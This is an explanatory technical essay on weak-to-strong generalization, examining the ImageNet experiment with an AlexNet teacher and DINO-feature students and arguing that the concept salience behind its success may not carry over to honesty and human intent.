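# Concept salience in pretrained features: does weak-to-strong success on ImageNet carry over to honesty and human intent?

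## What did the ImageNet weak-to-strong experiment do and find?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable neural network trained on a less capable network's labels to become more accurate than that network. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They reported it mostly in language models, which they tested on standard question-answering and text-classification tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. In an appendix, they also tested for the effect using photographs.

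The ImageNet experiment takes up about half a page. Its task, naming the object in a picture, is very different from the tasks that prompted the research, such as getting a model to answer honestly or to do what a person meant. Whether its success is evidence about those tasks depends a good deal on the details of the experiment.

### Why train a strong model on a weak model's labels?

Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the models' outputs and training the models to produce outputs like the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reader could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to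 run. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the paper, calls humans in that position "weak supervisors".

In 2023 nobody could study that situation directly, so the team used a small model (the teacher) in place of the human and a larger pretrained model (the student) in place of the future system. They held back the correct answers and used them for scoring, which the humans in the real situation could not do.

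A strong student model may be able to outperform its teacher because it may already have most of what the task requires. If its earlier training has taught it to represent the right distinction internally, the teacher only has to indicate which distinction is wanted, and even a rather unreliable teacher might manage that. This improvement isn't guaranteed, because training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's labels, and a good enough imitator would reproduce the mistakes too.

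### The teacher, the student and the pictures

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people sorted by hand according to the object shown. It became the standard test of object recognition through a yearly competition that began in 2010. Programs in the competition had to sort images into 1,000 classes, compared with 20 in an earlier benchmark (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The competition's images include a training set of more than a million and a validation set of 50,000 for checking how well a trained program does on pictures it wasn't trained on.

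The teacher was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Burns and colleagues took a copy already trained on ImageNet's human labels, which cover 1,000 classes, and ran it on the validation set. The class it ranked highest was correct for 56.6% of these images (its "top-1" accuracy). Its score on its own training images would have been higher and would have overstated its ability. Random guessing would score 0.1%, so AlexNet is weak only by comparison with later networks.

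To understand the student, it helps to know that modern vision models usually learn in two stages. In pretraining, the network trains on a large body of images and learns to turn any photograph into a list of numbers, called its features. Later training adapts the network to a particular task, building on these features instead of on raw pixels. Pretraining can use human labels, but in self-supervised learning the training signal comes from the images themselves. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced one such method, DINO, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. They ran it on ImageNet's photographs with the labels removed.

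Burns and colleagues used two networks that others had pretrained with DINO. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, an older design, with 23 million parameters. ViT-B/8 is a vision transformer with 85 million parameters. It cuts an image into small patches and processes them together. Its DINO features are also better, as the results below show.

Neither network can name anything. DINO gives it no vocabulary of classes, so somebody has to attach a classifier to the features, and the simplest one is a linear probe. Write $h(x)$ for the features of image $x$. For each class $k$ the probe computes a score

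$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k,$$

that is, it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The class with the highest score is the answer. Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and the constants $b_k$, while the network that computes $h(x)$ stays frozen. A probe therefore cannot invent a new way of seeing an image. If it separates spaniels from setters, then some weighted sum of the existing features already separated them.

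This makes a probe a more limited student than a network that retrains all its layers. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct labels for a group of language tasks, probes averaged 72% and full retraining averaged 82%. But when they ran weak-to-strong training with probes on language models, they got the same general pattern as with full retraining, so the ImageNet effect probably didn't come from using a probe.

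AlexNet labeled the validation images. The experimenters trained a probe on the DINO features of 40,000 of these images, using AlexNet's labels, and tested it on the remaining 10,000 against the human labels. They then trained another probe on the same features with the correct labels. The accuracy of that second probe is the ceiling, which shows how well the student could have done with a perfect teacher. The ResNet-50 probes made 20 passes through the training images, and the ViT-B/8 probes made five.

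### The results

Both students beat AlexNet.

| DINO features | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Student minus teacher | Ceiling minus teacher | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 7.1 points | about 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 18.3 points | about 42% |

On 10,000 test images, the ViT-B/8 student gave roughly 760 more correct answers than AlexNet, even though its probe was trained only on AlexNet's answers.

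AlexNet labels most photographs of a given class correctly and spreads its mistakes over various other classes, which plausibly explains how a probe trained on its labels can outperform it. If DINO gives photographs of that class similar features, the probe has to treat them similarly, since it applies the same weights to all of them, and it tends to predict the label that most of them carry. This explanation requires the features to group the images by class and the mistakes to be scattered. Burns and colleagues warn that a student may well copy a teacher's errors when the errors are systematic and easy to learn. A probe on ResNet-50's 2,048 features has about two million weights to set from 40,000 images, so it has enough capacity to learn some errors along with the classes.

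The last column of the table holds the measure that Burns and colleagues introduced for comparing such results, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

with all three terms in accuracy. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that weak labels did as much good as correct ones. It goes negative when the student ends up worse than the teacher. For ResNet-50 the sum is 4.1/7.1, or about 58%, and for ViT-B/8 it is 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. The measure is still in use. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model spent five days looking for training methods that would raise it. It does require a ceiling, and so it requires correct labels. For a task that no human can judge, nobody could calculate it.

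The better features gave a larger gain, 7.6 points against 4.1, but a smaller PGR. Moving from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/8 raised the student by 3.5 points and the ceiling by 11.2, so the student improved but fell further short of what its features would have allowed. The stronger model therefore made better use of the weak teacher if judged by gain, but not if judged by PGR.

However, I would be wary of relying on the second number, because much of it comes from the ceiling, which is a fairly specific one.

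Caron and colleagues tested the same two kinds of network the usual way, by training the linear classifier on ImageNet's full training set, and got 75.3% for ResNet-50 and 80.1% for ViT-B/8. The probes of Burns and colleagues had only 40,000 labels, about 40 per class, and reached 63.7% and 74.9%. The shortage of labels lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 11 points and ViT-B/8's by only about five. With the higher figures as ceilings in the PGR formula, ResNet-50 recovers 4.1/18.7, or 22%, and ViT-B/8 recovers 7.6/23.5, or 32%, which reverses their order. These percentages may understate both students, which might also have gained from a million weak labels. Still, the reversal shows that the link between better features and a smaller PGR depends partly on how many images the experimenters used.

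The ResNet-50 figure is also very sensitive to small changes in student accuracy. The teacher and the ceiling are only 7.1 points apart, so each extra point of student accuracy adds 14 points of PGR. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) repeated this pairing with a teacher at 56.3% and a ceiling of 64.0%, both very close to the 2023 values. It reported a PGR of 74%, with a standard deviation of almost six points across five random splits of the images. That PGR implies a student accuracy of about 62%, little more than one point above the original.

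They also ran the ViT-B/8 pairing, using a slightly weaker AlexNet whose final layer they had retrained. The teacher scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, which gives a PGR of about 61%. ResNet-50 still has the higher PGR and the smaller absolute gain, but both PGRs are well above those of 2023. The training recipe also matters. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) kept AlexNet and the DINO ViT-B/8 features, but replaced the single linear classifier with a weighted blend of 100 and changed the formula that scores the student's disagreement with its teacher. Its student also finished above 64.2%.

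The 58% and 42% figures come from one simple recipe, tested in 2023 with one teacher and two sets of features. The basic finding has held up in reruns, with a probe on DINO features scoring well above the AlexNet that labeled its data. Later vision studies have extended the method. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-Based Classification* applies it to models that link images with text, and *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) cites work on other large vision models and on detecting objects in laser scans.

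### Why the experiment used DINO

Burns and colleagues ran the ImageNet experiment because of a weakness in their language-model results that they call pretraining leakage, not out of any particular interest in object recognition.

A language model pretrains on an enormous amount of human writing, which includes examples of people doing the very tasks that researchers later use to test the model. One of the paper's test sets, SciQ, consists of simple science questions, and the authors think it highly likely that similar questions, in some form, were in the pretraining text of their GPT-4 series models. A few hundred noisy labels from a teacher could therefore be enough to bring out something close to what the student has already read, including the correct answers.

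The most important abilities of a system that surpasses people might have no examples in human writing, because no human could have written them. The system might have learned these abilities through self-supervised learning or trial and error, in which case they would be latent, meaning that the model has them but its training data never presented them as tasks with right answers. Burns and colleagues suspect that latent abilities are harder to bring out. If so, success with language models in 2023 would make the problem look easier than it is.

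DINO offered a way to test this. It learned from pictures alone, without class labels from ImageNet or any other classification task, so there were no right answers to leak. The experimenters also couldn't take the shortcut of asking the network in words what a picture showed, as they could with a language model. The students still outperformed AlexNet. Burns and colleagues concluded that weak-to-strong generalization is not confined to language and can work where the student's knowledge of the task is latent. They presented the result as a proof of concept and asked for more systematic work on leakage.

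The experiment rules out class labels in pretraining as the source of the students' gains, because there weren't any. But a network pretrained without labels can still have features that suit one set of classes far better than another. DINO trained on ImageNet's own photographs, which people had collected to illustrate those 1,000 classes. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper on DINO's successor, notes that researchers developed most self-supervised methods using ImageNet accuracy as a debugging signal. They were therefore unlikely to keep methods whose features failed to separate these classes.

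Ruling out leakage would show that the student had not already seen the answers, but not how easily it could find the concept in its features using the teacher's imperfect labels. The experiment tested only one way of sorting 50,000 photographs into 1,000 groups, and that grouping may be especially prominent in DINO's features. If so, the student would have needed little help from AlexNet's labels, and an equally accurate teacher might achieve much less with a concept that is less prominent in the features.

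## What does it mean for a concept to be salient, and what is the argument from salience?

This kind of prominence is usually called salience. Burns and colleagues suggested that weak-to-strong generalization may be feasible when the concept is already salient to the strong model, and they ran several experiments on that idea. They did not define the term precisely, and they list finding a good definition as an open problem. A workable definition, close to their usage, is that a concept is salient to a model if the model's features make the concept easy to pick out with few labels, poor labels or none.

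### Present, decodable and salient

A concept is present in a model's features if some calculation on those features, however complicated, gives the right class. It is decodable if a linear probe can learn to find the class from enough correct labels. Every decodable concept is present, but the reverse isn't true. For example, suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1, and the concept is "both have the same sign". Multiplying the features always gives the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right.

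Salience matters because a decodable concept may still need a great many labels. As a simple example, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that one can sort the images in Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with color added, into two classes by either color or digit.

Suppose the pictures show 3s and 8s in red or green, with all four combinations equally common, and an imaginary network turns each picture into 1,002 features. One feature is +5 for red and −5 for green. Another is +1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8. The remaining 1,000 vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, and reflect things like the slant and thickness of the strokes. Now label some pictures, average the features of each class, and assign every new picture to the class with the nearer average. This is about the simplest linear classifier there is. With $n$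 labels split evenly between the classes, its accuracy is roughly

$$\Phi\left((1-2p)\,a^2\sqrt{n/V}\right),$$

where $a$ is the size of the feature that carries the concept (5 or 1), $p$ is the share of labels that are wrong at random, $V$ is the sum of the squared variances of all the other features (1,001 for color and 1,625 for digit), and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability.

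| Training labels | Accuracy by color | Accuracy by digit |
|---|---|---|
| 10, all correct | 99% | 53% |
| 1,000, of which 40% are wrong | nearly 100% | 56% |
| 10,000, all correct | nearly 100% | 99% |

Both labelings are decodable, and somebody who looked only at the bottom row would think them equally easy. But ten labels are enough to find the color, while for the digit they leave the classifier close to guessing. The middle row is a weak-to-strong experiment in miniature. The teacher is right 60% of the time in both cases. The student that learns color from it becomes almost perfect, and the student that learns digits ends up worse than its teacher. (The example is generous to students in one respect, since real teachers don't make their mistakes at random.)

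Real networks have biases of this sort too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the color of either shape indicated the class with 90% reliability. A ResNet-18 trained on these images relied more on whichever shape was larger. With the size ratio fixed at four to one, it relied too heavily on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive.

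Availability is closely related to salience, but in this test two cues competed to explain the same labels, whereas a test of salience would probe pretrained features with a handful of examples. Purely linear models showed little of this bias in related experiments with 3,200 training examples. That fits the table, where a linear classifier also catches up on digits once it has enough correct labels.

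### How could anyone measure it?

Burns and colleagues propose the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels as one possible measure of salience. This measure is convenient because there are far fewer possibilities to search through if a weighted sum of the features already gives the answer. But it measures decodability, so it would miss the difference between color and digit in the example above. It can also miss a concept that the model represents nonlinearly.

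Their own study of probes on language tasks shows this second problem. With correct labels, the probes averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for finetuning, which retrains all of the model's weights. The model could therefore achieve the higher accuracy, but probes on its original final-layer features did not.

The team then finetuned the model on a weak teacher's labels, froze it, and trained a new probe on its features with correct labels. The new probe averaged 78%, up from 72% for the earlier probe, which closed 60% of the ten-point gap. Both probes were of the same kind and learned from correct labels, so the improvement came from changes in the features, even though the labels used for finetuning were partly wrong. Somehow the finetuning had made the concept more linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the features followed the correct answers more closely.

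A plausible explanation is that most of the weak labels were correct, so finetuning strengthened whatever internal calculation agreed with them. The model would also have learned some of the teacher's errors, but a new probe trained on correct labels need not reproduce them. Consistent with this, the 78% was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the model finetuned on weak labels alone. Burns and colleagues cite a related finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers even though their features represented the intended concept surprisingly well.

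The result is an average over a subset of the language tasks, and the procedure is not a usable training method because its last step needs correct labels. The comparison also lacks a control in which the model trains further on the same texts without the teacher's labels, so some of the six points could come from greater familiarity with the texts. Still, the result suggests that weak labels can make a concept easier to read, and that salience can change after pretraining. Salience could not have changed in the ImageNet experiment because the DINO networks stayed frozen.

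Accuracy from a few labels comes closer to the definition. Burns and colleagues tried something similar by putting five correctly labeled examples in a language model's prompt. For their largest models, this became competitive with finetuning on many tasks, which suggests that the relevant concepts were easy to elicit. But a few examples can also teach a model other things, such as the expected form of an answer. Having only a few correct labels also differs from having thousands with systematic mistakes, and a model might learn a concept from one and not the other.

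Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a more exact version of the idea. They want to tell apart training that elicits an ability the model already has and training that teaches a new one. Their measure adds up how much information the model absorbs from its labels:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right).$$

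Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits needed to encode label $i$ using the model's predictions just before it trains on that label. Labels that the model considers less likely need more bits. $L_{\text{final}}$ is the average number of bits per label that the finished model needs on new examples. Suppose a model starts by guessing between two classes, at one bit per label, and ends at 0.1 bits. If it gets there within 20 labels, it has absorbed at most 18 bits, but if it needs 2,000 labels, it may have absorbed as many as 1,800. A salient concept should give a small total, but so does a concept that the model cannot learn at all. Donoway and colleagues show that random labels give a total near zero because they contain nothing for the model to absorb. The measure therefore only makes sense alongside the model's final accuracy.

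The strictest test uses no labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained language model label a set of examples by itself. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and keeps revising them, searching for a set that scores highly on

$$U = \alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - I.$$

The sum is large when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others, as it should if the labels all express one concept that the model recognizes. $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to a math problem both being marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can spot common misconceptions, finetuning on these self-made labels gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for correct labels.

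Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, chose that one as their preferred poem, and asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than chance. A probe trained on labels could presumably detect a mention of the sun easily, but the model failed to infer that "better" meant mentioning the sun. Whether a concept is salient thus depends partly on the examples and the question.

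A different limitation of recovery without labels is that it tends to find only the most salient concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several such methods on political statements that can be sorted by either factual correctness or political leaning. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, nearly all the methods still produced labels that matched political leaning better. A test based on recovery without labels would therefore count the second most salient concept as a failure, even though it might need only a little steering.

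The outcome also depends on the method. An older technique, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to give opposite answers to contradictory statements. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues got only 63% from it, compared with 90.9% from their own algorithm. Someone who saw only the lower score would have judged truth to be much less salient.

Zero-shot prompting, or asking the model in words without giving examples, is the quickest check for salience and probably the least trustworthy. Wen and colleagues found that even with a carefully optimized prompt, pretrained models often did no better than chance on benchmarks that their method later solved without labels. Donoway and colleagues point out that an ability a model has but doesn't show can look exactly like one it lacks. Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting may also make a model look more capable than it is on tasks that resemble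 its pretraining text. Prompting also can't be used on DINO, which doesn't process text.

Salience could instead be measured by how much a model has to change before it expresses the concept. Burns and colleagues hope that important concepts require "not too much" change, and dividing the Donoway measure by the number of trainable weights is one way to quantify this. Penalizing large weights in a linear probe has a similar effect, because it favors concepts that the probe can read with small weights. But the result depends on the features' units. In the colored-digit example, the digit needs a weight five times as large as the color does. Multiplying the digit feature by five would remove this difference without adding any information.

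EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, tried probes of this kind on the language model Llama 3 8B, reasoning that stronger penalties would push the probes toward salient concepts. The probes mostly did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong finetuning. So relying more on a model's salient features doesn't reliably help, perhaps because the most salient concept isn't always the intended one.

None of these measures is good enough to define salience. Few-label and label-free accuracy are the most informative about it, and probe accuracy is mainly useful for ruling out that a concept is missing.

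### The argument in premises

The argument against reading too much into the ImageNet result runs as follows:

1. A student's gain over its teacher depends on how salient the target concept is in the student's features.
2. ImageNet's object classes are unusually salient in the features of networks like DINO.
3. Honesty and human intent may be less salient in the features of the models that people want to align.
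4. Therefore, a gain like the one on ImageNet may not carry over to honesty and human intent.

No published work seems to make this whole argument about the ImageNet experiment. Its parts come from different sources, and some are better supported than others.

Burns and colleagues give the first premise as an intuition, and EleutherAI explains in a blog post on its own weak-to-strong experiments that a strong model easily learns tasks that are already salient to it, whereas the weak model's flawed rules of thumb may not be. EleutherAI compares this to a prior in Bayesian statistics, the probability assigned to a hypothesis before any data come in. The weak model's rules produced the labels, so the labels fit those rules better than they fit the truth, but the strong model starts with a higher prior on the truth. On this account, the concept only has to be salient relative to the weak model's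 errors, so a fairly obscure concept could still produce a gain if the errors were more obscure.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence for this. It tested hundreds of snapshots of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points during pretraining. Only the later snapshots beat their teachers. Success also correlated with how well a linear probe could read the concept, and the paper's theory expresses the match between pretraining and task as a single alignment coefficient. But models improve in many ways during pretraining, so the correlation doesn't show that the linear representation caused the gain. A probe is also a better test of whether a concept can be decoded than of whether it is salient.

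Burns and colleagues came closer to intervening on salience. They trained models further on the text of chatbot conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred, hoping to make the preference task more salient. The performance gap recovered rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. They did not separately check that salience had increased, and they note that some replies came from humans or stronger models, which might have leaked useful information.

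The ImageNet results fit the premise when measured by gain in accuracy. ViT-B/8 gained more than ResNet-50 and was hurt less by the shortage of correct labels, which suggests, by the few-label measure, that the classes are more salient in its features. But two networks are far too few to establish a pattern, and these two differ in many other ways.

Burns and colleagues do not assert the second premise. They treat the ImageNet classes as latent knowledge, which they suspect is harder to elicit, but a latent concept can still be salient. In the colored-digit example, color would be easy to find even if nobody had ever labeled a picture by color. Showing that the ImageNet classes are unusually salient would require comparing them with other ways of sorting the same images, which Burns and colleagues did not do in the 2023 experiment.

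Burns and colleagues take the opposite position on the third premise, but only as an assumption. Their alignment plan assumes that some concept, such as honesty, will be natural enough to a future model for people to elicit it. They list this among the assumptions that they do not consider valid by default and want researchers to test. They also distinguish honesty, which is whether a model reports what it believes, from truthfulness, which is whether its reports are true. Most experiments measure something closer to truthfulness, because researchers can check an answer more easily than a belief.

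Canavan and colleagues provide the best evidence for the premise. Besides the political statements, they used math problems in which a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks, to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, so a person's opinion seems to interfere more than punctuation does.

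The TruthfulQA result of Wen and colleagues suggests the opposite. So does their test of judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. In that test, training on the model's own labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' labels. Truth and helpfulness can evidently be salient enough to be learned without human labels. Canavan and colleagues reply that standard benchmarks often contain no rival concept more salient than truth, which makes these methods look better than they are. Together, the findings suggest that the salience of truth varies a good deal with the material. The salience of intent may vary more, because what a particular person wants can be arbitrary, such as a preference for poems about the sun.

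Other writers have reached conclusions close to the fourth line with different arguments. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* warns of important differences between existing experiments and the real goal of alignment. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, argues that the method depends on the pretraining data containing something close to the desired behavior. If so, the best human performance in that data would roughly limit how well a student could perform. This worry is about behavior missing from the pretraining data, whereas the salience argument applies even to concepts that the model has learned well.

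Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the gain may not carry over. A concept that is less salient than an object class could still be salient enough for that. Weak labels might also recover a concept that label-free methods miss, because a teacher that is right more often than not about factual correctness gives the student some training signal to learn that concept rather than political leaning. Canavan and colleagues did not test any weak-to-strong methods, so their results do not show how much a poor teacher would help.

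## Why are ImageNet classes so salient in features learned without labels?

DINO was trained without labels, so if ImageNet's classes are salient in its features, that salience must come from the training method, the training photographs, or both. The training method is easier to examine.

### How DINO learns

To match its outputs for different crops of a photograph, DINO uses two networks of identical design. The learner changes through training, and the target network supplies the outputs that the learner has to match. (Caron and colleagues call them the student and the teacher, but they have nothing to do with the student and teacher of a weak-to-strong experiment.)

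Take a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn. The program cuts two large crops from it, each typically covering more than half of the picture, and several small ones. It also shifts the colors at random and blurs some of the crops. The target network processes only the large crops, while the learner processes all of them. Each network turns a crop into 65,536 scores, which have no assigned meaning, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then adjusts the learner to reduce

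$$-\sum_{k} P_t^{(k)}(x)\,\log P_s^{(k)}(x'),$$

where $x$ is a large crop, $x'$ is a different crop of the same photograph, and $P_t$ and $P_s$ are the probabilities from the target network and the learner. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. If $x$ shows most of the dog and $x'$ shows only an ear, the learner has to produce from the ear what the target network produced from the dog.

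The target network's weights are a slow running average of the learner's. Both networks could satisfy the formula by giving every photograph the same output. To prevent this, DINO adjusts the target network's scores. It subtracts their running average so that no one score dominates, and it exaggerates the remaining differences so that the probabilities don't become uniform. Averaging the weights is also essential. When Caron and colleagues used a plain copy of the learner as the target network, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. After training, researchers drop the layers that compute the 65,536 scores and keep the features that feed into them.

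The spaniel's position, apparent size and exact color vary from crop to crop, so they are of little use for matching the outputs. But every crop comes from a picture of a spaniel, and most also show the lawn.

Training a network to match crops of the same photograph can indirectly bring two different spaniels together, because an ear in one photograph can look much like an ear in another. If the network gives the two ears similar outputs, and training pulls each ear's output toward that of its own dog, then the two dogs end up with similar outputs. This plausibly explains how classes form without labels. The small crops do seem to matter, since removing them lowered the accuracy of a linear probe on a small vision transformer from 76.1% to 72.5%.

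DINO retains some information about position. A vision transformer also produces an output for each patch of the image, and Caron and colleagues used these outputs to track objects across video frames with no further training. Position is therefore probably still decodable, but the training does nothing to make it salient in the features of the whole image.

The distortions also reflect human decisions about what matters in a picture. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that such decisions are a form of human supervision, even without labels. Lao's example is mirror-reversal, which makes no difference to most objects but can change the meaning of a road sign. Someone who trains a network to ignore mirror-reversal assumes the network is for recognizing ordinary objects. Similarly, DINO's color shifts presumably make its features less suited to sorting cars by color.

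Comparing DINO with another pretraining method shows that the photographs alone can't explain why the classes are so salient. MAE (masked autoencoder) hides patches of a photograph and trains a network to fill them in. *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (2025) applied the same clustering method to features from DINO and MAE, both pretrained on ImageNet without labels. DINO's features gave the clustering method a good starting point, but the method failed with MAE's. According to the paper, it failed because MAE's features work best after further training with labels and are less suited to separating groups. To fill in a patch of lawn, a network needs detailed information about color and texture, which may have little to do with the class of the object in the photograph.

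### What the photographs contribute

ImageNet's creators collected images one class at a time, taking the classes from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Annotators looked at candidate images alongside a class name and judged whether each image contained that object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that only images with a high selection frequency, the share of annotators who said yes, entered the dataset.

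This filter removed many of the pictures that people find hard to recognize, which tend to be hard for networks too. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new test images and sorted them into five groups by selection frequency. Frequency strongly influenced the accuracy of image classifiers, both on the new images and on ImageNet's original validation set. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found a looser relationship between whole classes, where a higher selection frequency generally, but not always, went with higher accuracy. For instance, people may all agree that a picture contains a certain object, but the picture can still be hard to learn from because it shows other objects too.

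Burns and colleagues trained and tested their probes on validation images, which had passed through this filter. DINO's training images had passed through it too. Every stage of the experiment therefore used pictures whose class was clear to humans.

Removing the labels doesn't undo this selection. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, nearly 1,300 for each of its 1,000 classes. A random sample of that many of the world's photographs would not contain anywhere near 1,300 of each. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) lists three ways ImageNet is unusual. Its images show a single object in the center, its classes are equally common, and the objects have distinctive visual features, such as the few key details that distinguish bird species. Each should help a method like DINO form groups that match the classes.

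The central object is particularly helpful because DINO trains the network to treat different crops of a picture as the same thing. If one dog fills the picture, almost any crop contains part of it. In a picture of a kitchen, one crop might contain a kettle and another a chair, and DINO would still train the network to match them.

*Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) tested this with MoCo v2, a different self-supervised method that also relies on crops. The experimenters first pretrained it on MS COCO, which contains everyday scenes with several objects in each. The features were worse at telling objects apart than features learned from a tenth of ImageNet. Pretraining instead on single objects cut out of the COCO scenes gave features that were better at telling objects apart. Since the cutouts came from COCO, the improvement suggests that the framing of the photographs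 matters, not just ImageNet's choice of subjects.

What DINO makes salient also depends heavily on what its training photographs show. Caron and colleagues used DINO to train the same small vision transformer without labels on two collections of about the same size, ImageNet and a set of 1.2 million photographs of landmarks. They then used the features to search for other photographs of a given building in Oxford or Paris. The score for such a search runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right photographs rank near the top. Pretraining on landmarks instead of ImageNet raised the score from 41.8 to 51.5 for Oxford and from 63.1 to 75.3 for Paris. In the ImageNet experiment, the pretraining photographs showed the same object classes that the probes later had to learn.

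### How much can be recovered without labels?

One direct test of whether the classes are salient in the resulting features is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares a new photograph with all the labeled ones, finds the 20 with the most similar features and takes a vote among their labels. Caron and colleagues found that this classifier was 77.4% accurate on ViT-B/8, the stronger of the two networks in the weak-to-strong experiment, compared with 80.1% for a linear probe. On ResNet-50, the accuracies were 67.5% and 75.3%.

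A nearest-neighbor classifier learns no weights, so it can't concentrate on the useful features and ignore the rest. On the colored digits from the earlier example, it would mostly find neighbors of the same color and do badly at telling 3s from 8s. On ViT-B/8 it comes close to a probe, which means that photographs with similar features overall usually belong to the same class. This shows how the features are arranged, but not how few labels a classifier needs to use them, because the nearest-neighbor classifier uses all 1.28 million.

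Caron and colleagues trained classifiers on 1% of the ImageNet labels, or about 13 per class. A small vision transformer reached 64.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 55.1%. With all the labels, the transformer reached 75.7%. They repeated the test with Places205, where the classes are kinds of scene instead of objects, and the transformer scored 46.3% and ResNet-50 46.5%. The transformer's advantage of more than nine points on ImageNet had disappeared, which suggests that its features were better specifically for classes like those of the photographs it was pretrained on.

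Clustering uses no labels at all. A program divides the photographs into 1,000 groups by the similarity of their features. To score the result, researchers pair each group with a class, choosing the pairing with the best overall agreement, and count the photographs whose group is paired with their own class. *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (Baydar and Akbas, 2025) lists 58.4% for an earlier method, TEMI, on DINO features from a vision transformer.

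That is slightly higher than the 56.6% of AlexNet, the teacher in the weak-to-strong experiment, even though the grouping was made without any labels. Perhaps the student needed AlexNet's labels mostly to learn which name went with which group.

The comparison isn't exact. TEMI's score relies on the correct labels for the pairing, and its network cut images into larger patches than ViT-B/8 does. The student also reached 64.2%, well above the clustering result, so AlexNet's labels may have helped draw the boundaries between groups as well as name them. But if a mediocre teacher mainly has to name groups that already exist, it is much less surprising that the student overtakes it.

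Newer features allow more accurate clustering. Baydar and Akbas reached 70.4% accuracy with DINOv2 features. Their method trains many clusterings to group similar photographs, then combines the clusterings.

Clustering assumes that things of the same class look similar. Gadetsky and Brbić (2023), in *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, start from a different assumption, that a human labeling is one that simple classifiers can learn easily from more than one network's features. Their method, HUME, proposes a labeling of the images, trains a linear classifier on some of them using the proposed labels, and checks whether it predicts the proposed labels of the others. In its general form, it looks for the labeling $\tau$ that minimizes

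$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_1^{\tau}(X_{\text{test}}),\,\tau(X_{\text{test}})\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(f_2^{\tau}(X_{\text{test}}),\,\tau(X_{\text{test}})\big),$$

where $f_1^{\tau}$ and $f_2^{\tau}$ are linear classifiers trained on the features of two different networks, $X_{\text{test}}$ is the set of images held back from their training, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures their errors. The correct labels don't appear anywhere in the formula.

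Gadetsky and Brbić ran the search 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The error that HUME minimizes had a correlation of 0.93 with the distance between the proposed labeling and the human one, so labelings that were easier to learn tended to be closer to what people had chosen. On ImageNet, with features from MoCo v2 and DINOv2, HUME recovered the classes with 51.1% accuracy, ten points more than the best earlier method in their comparison.

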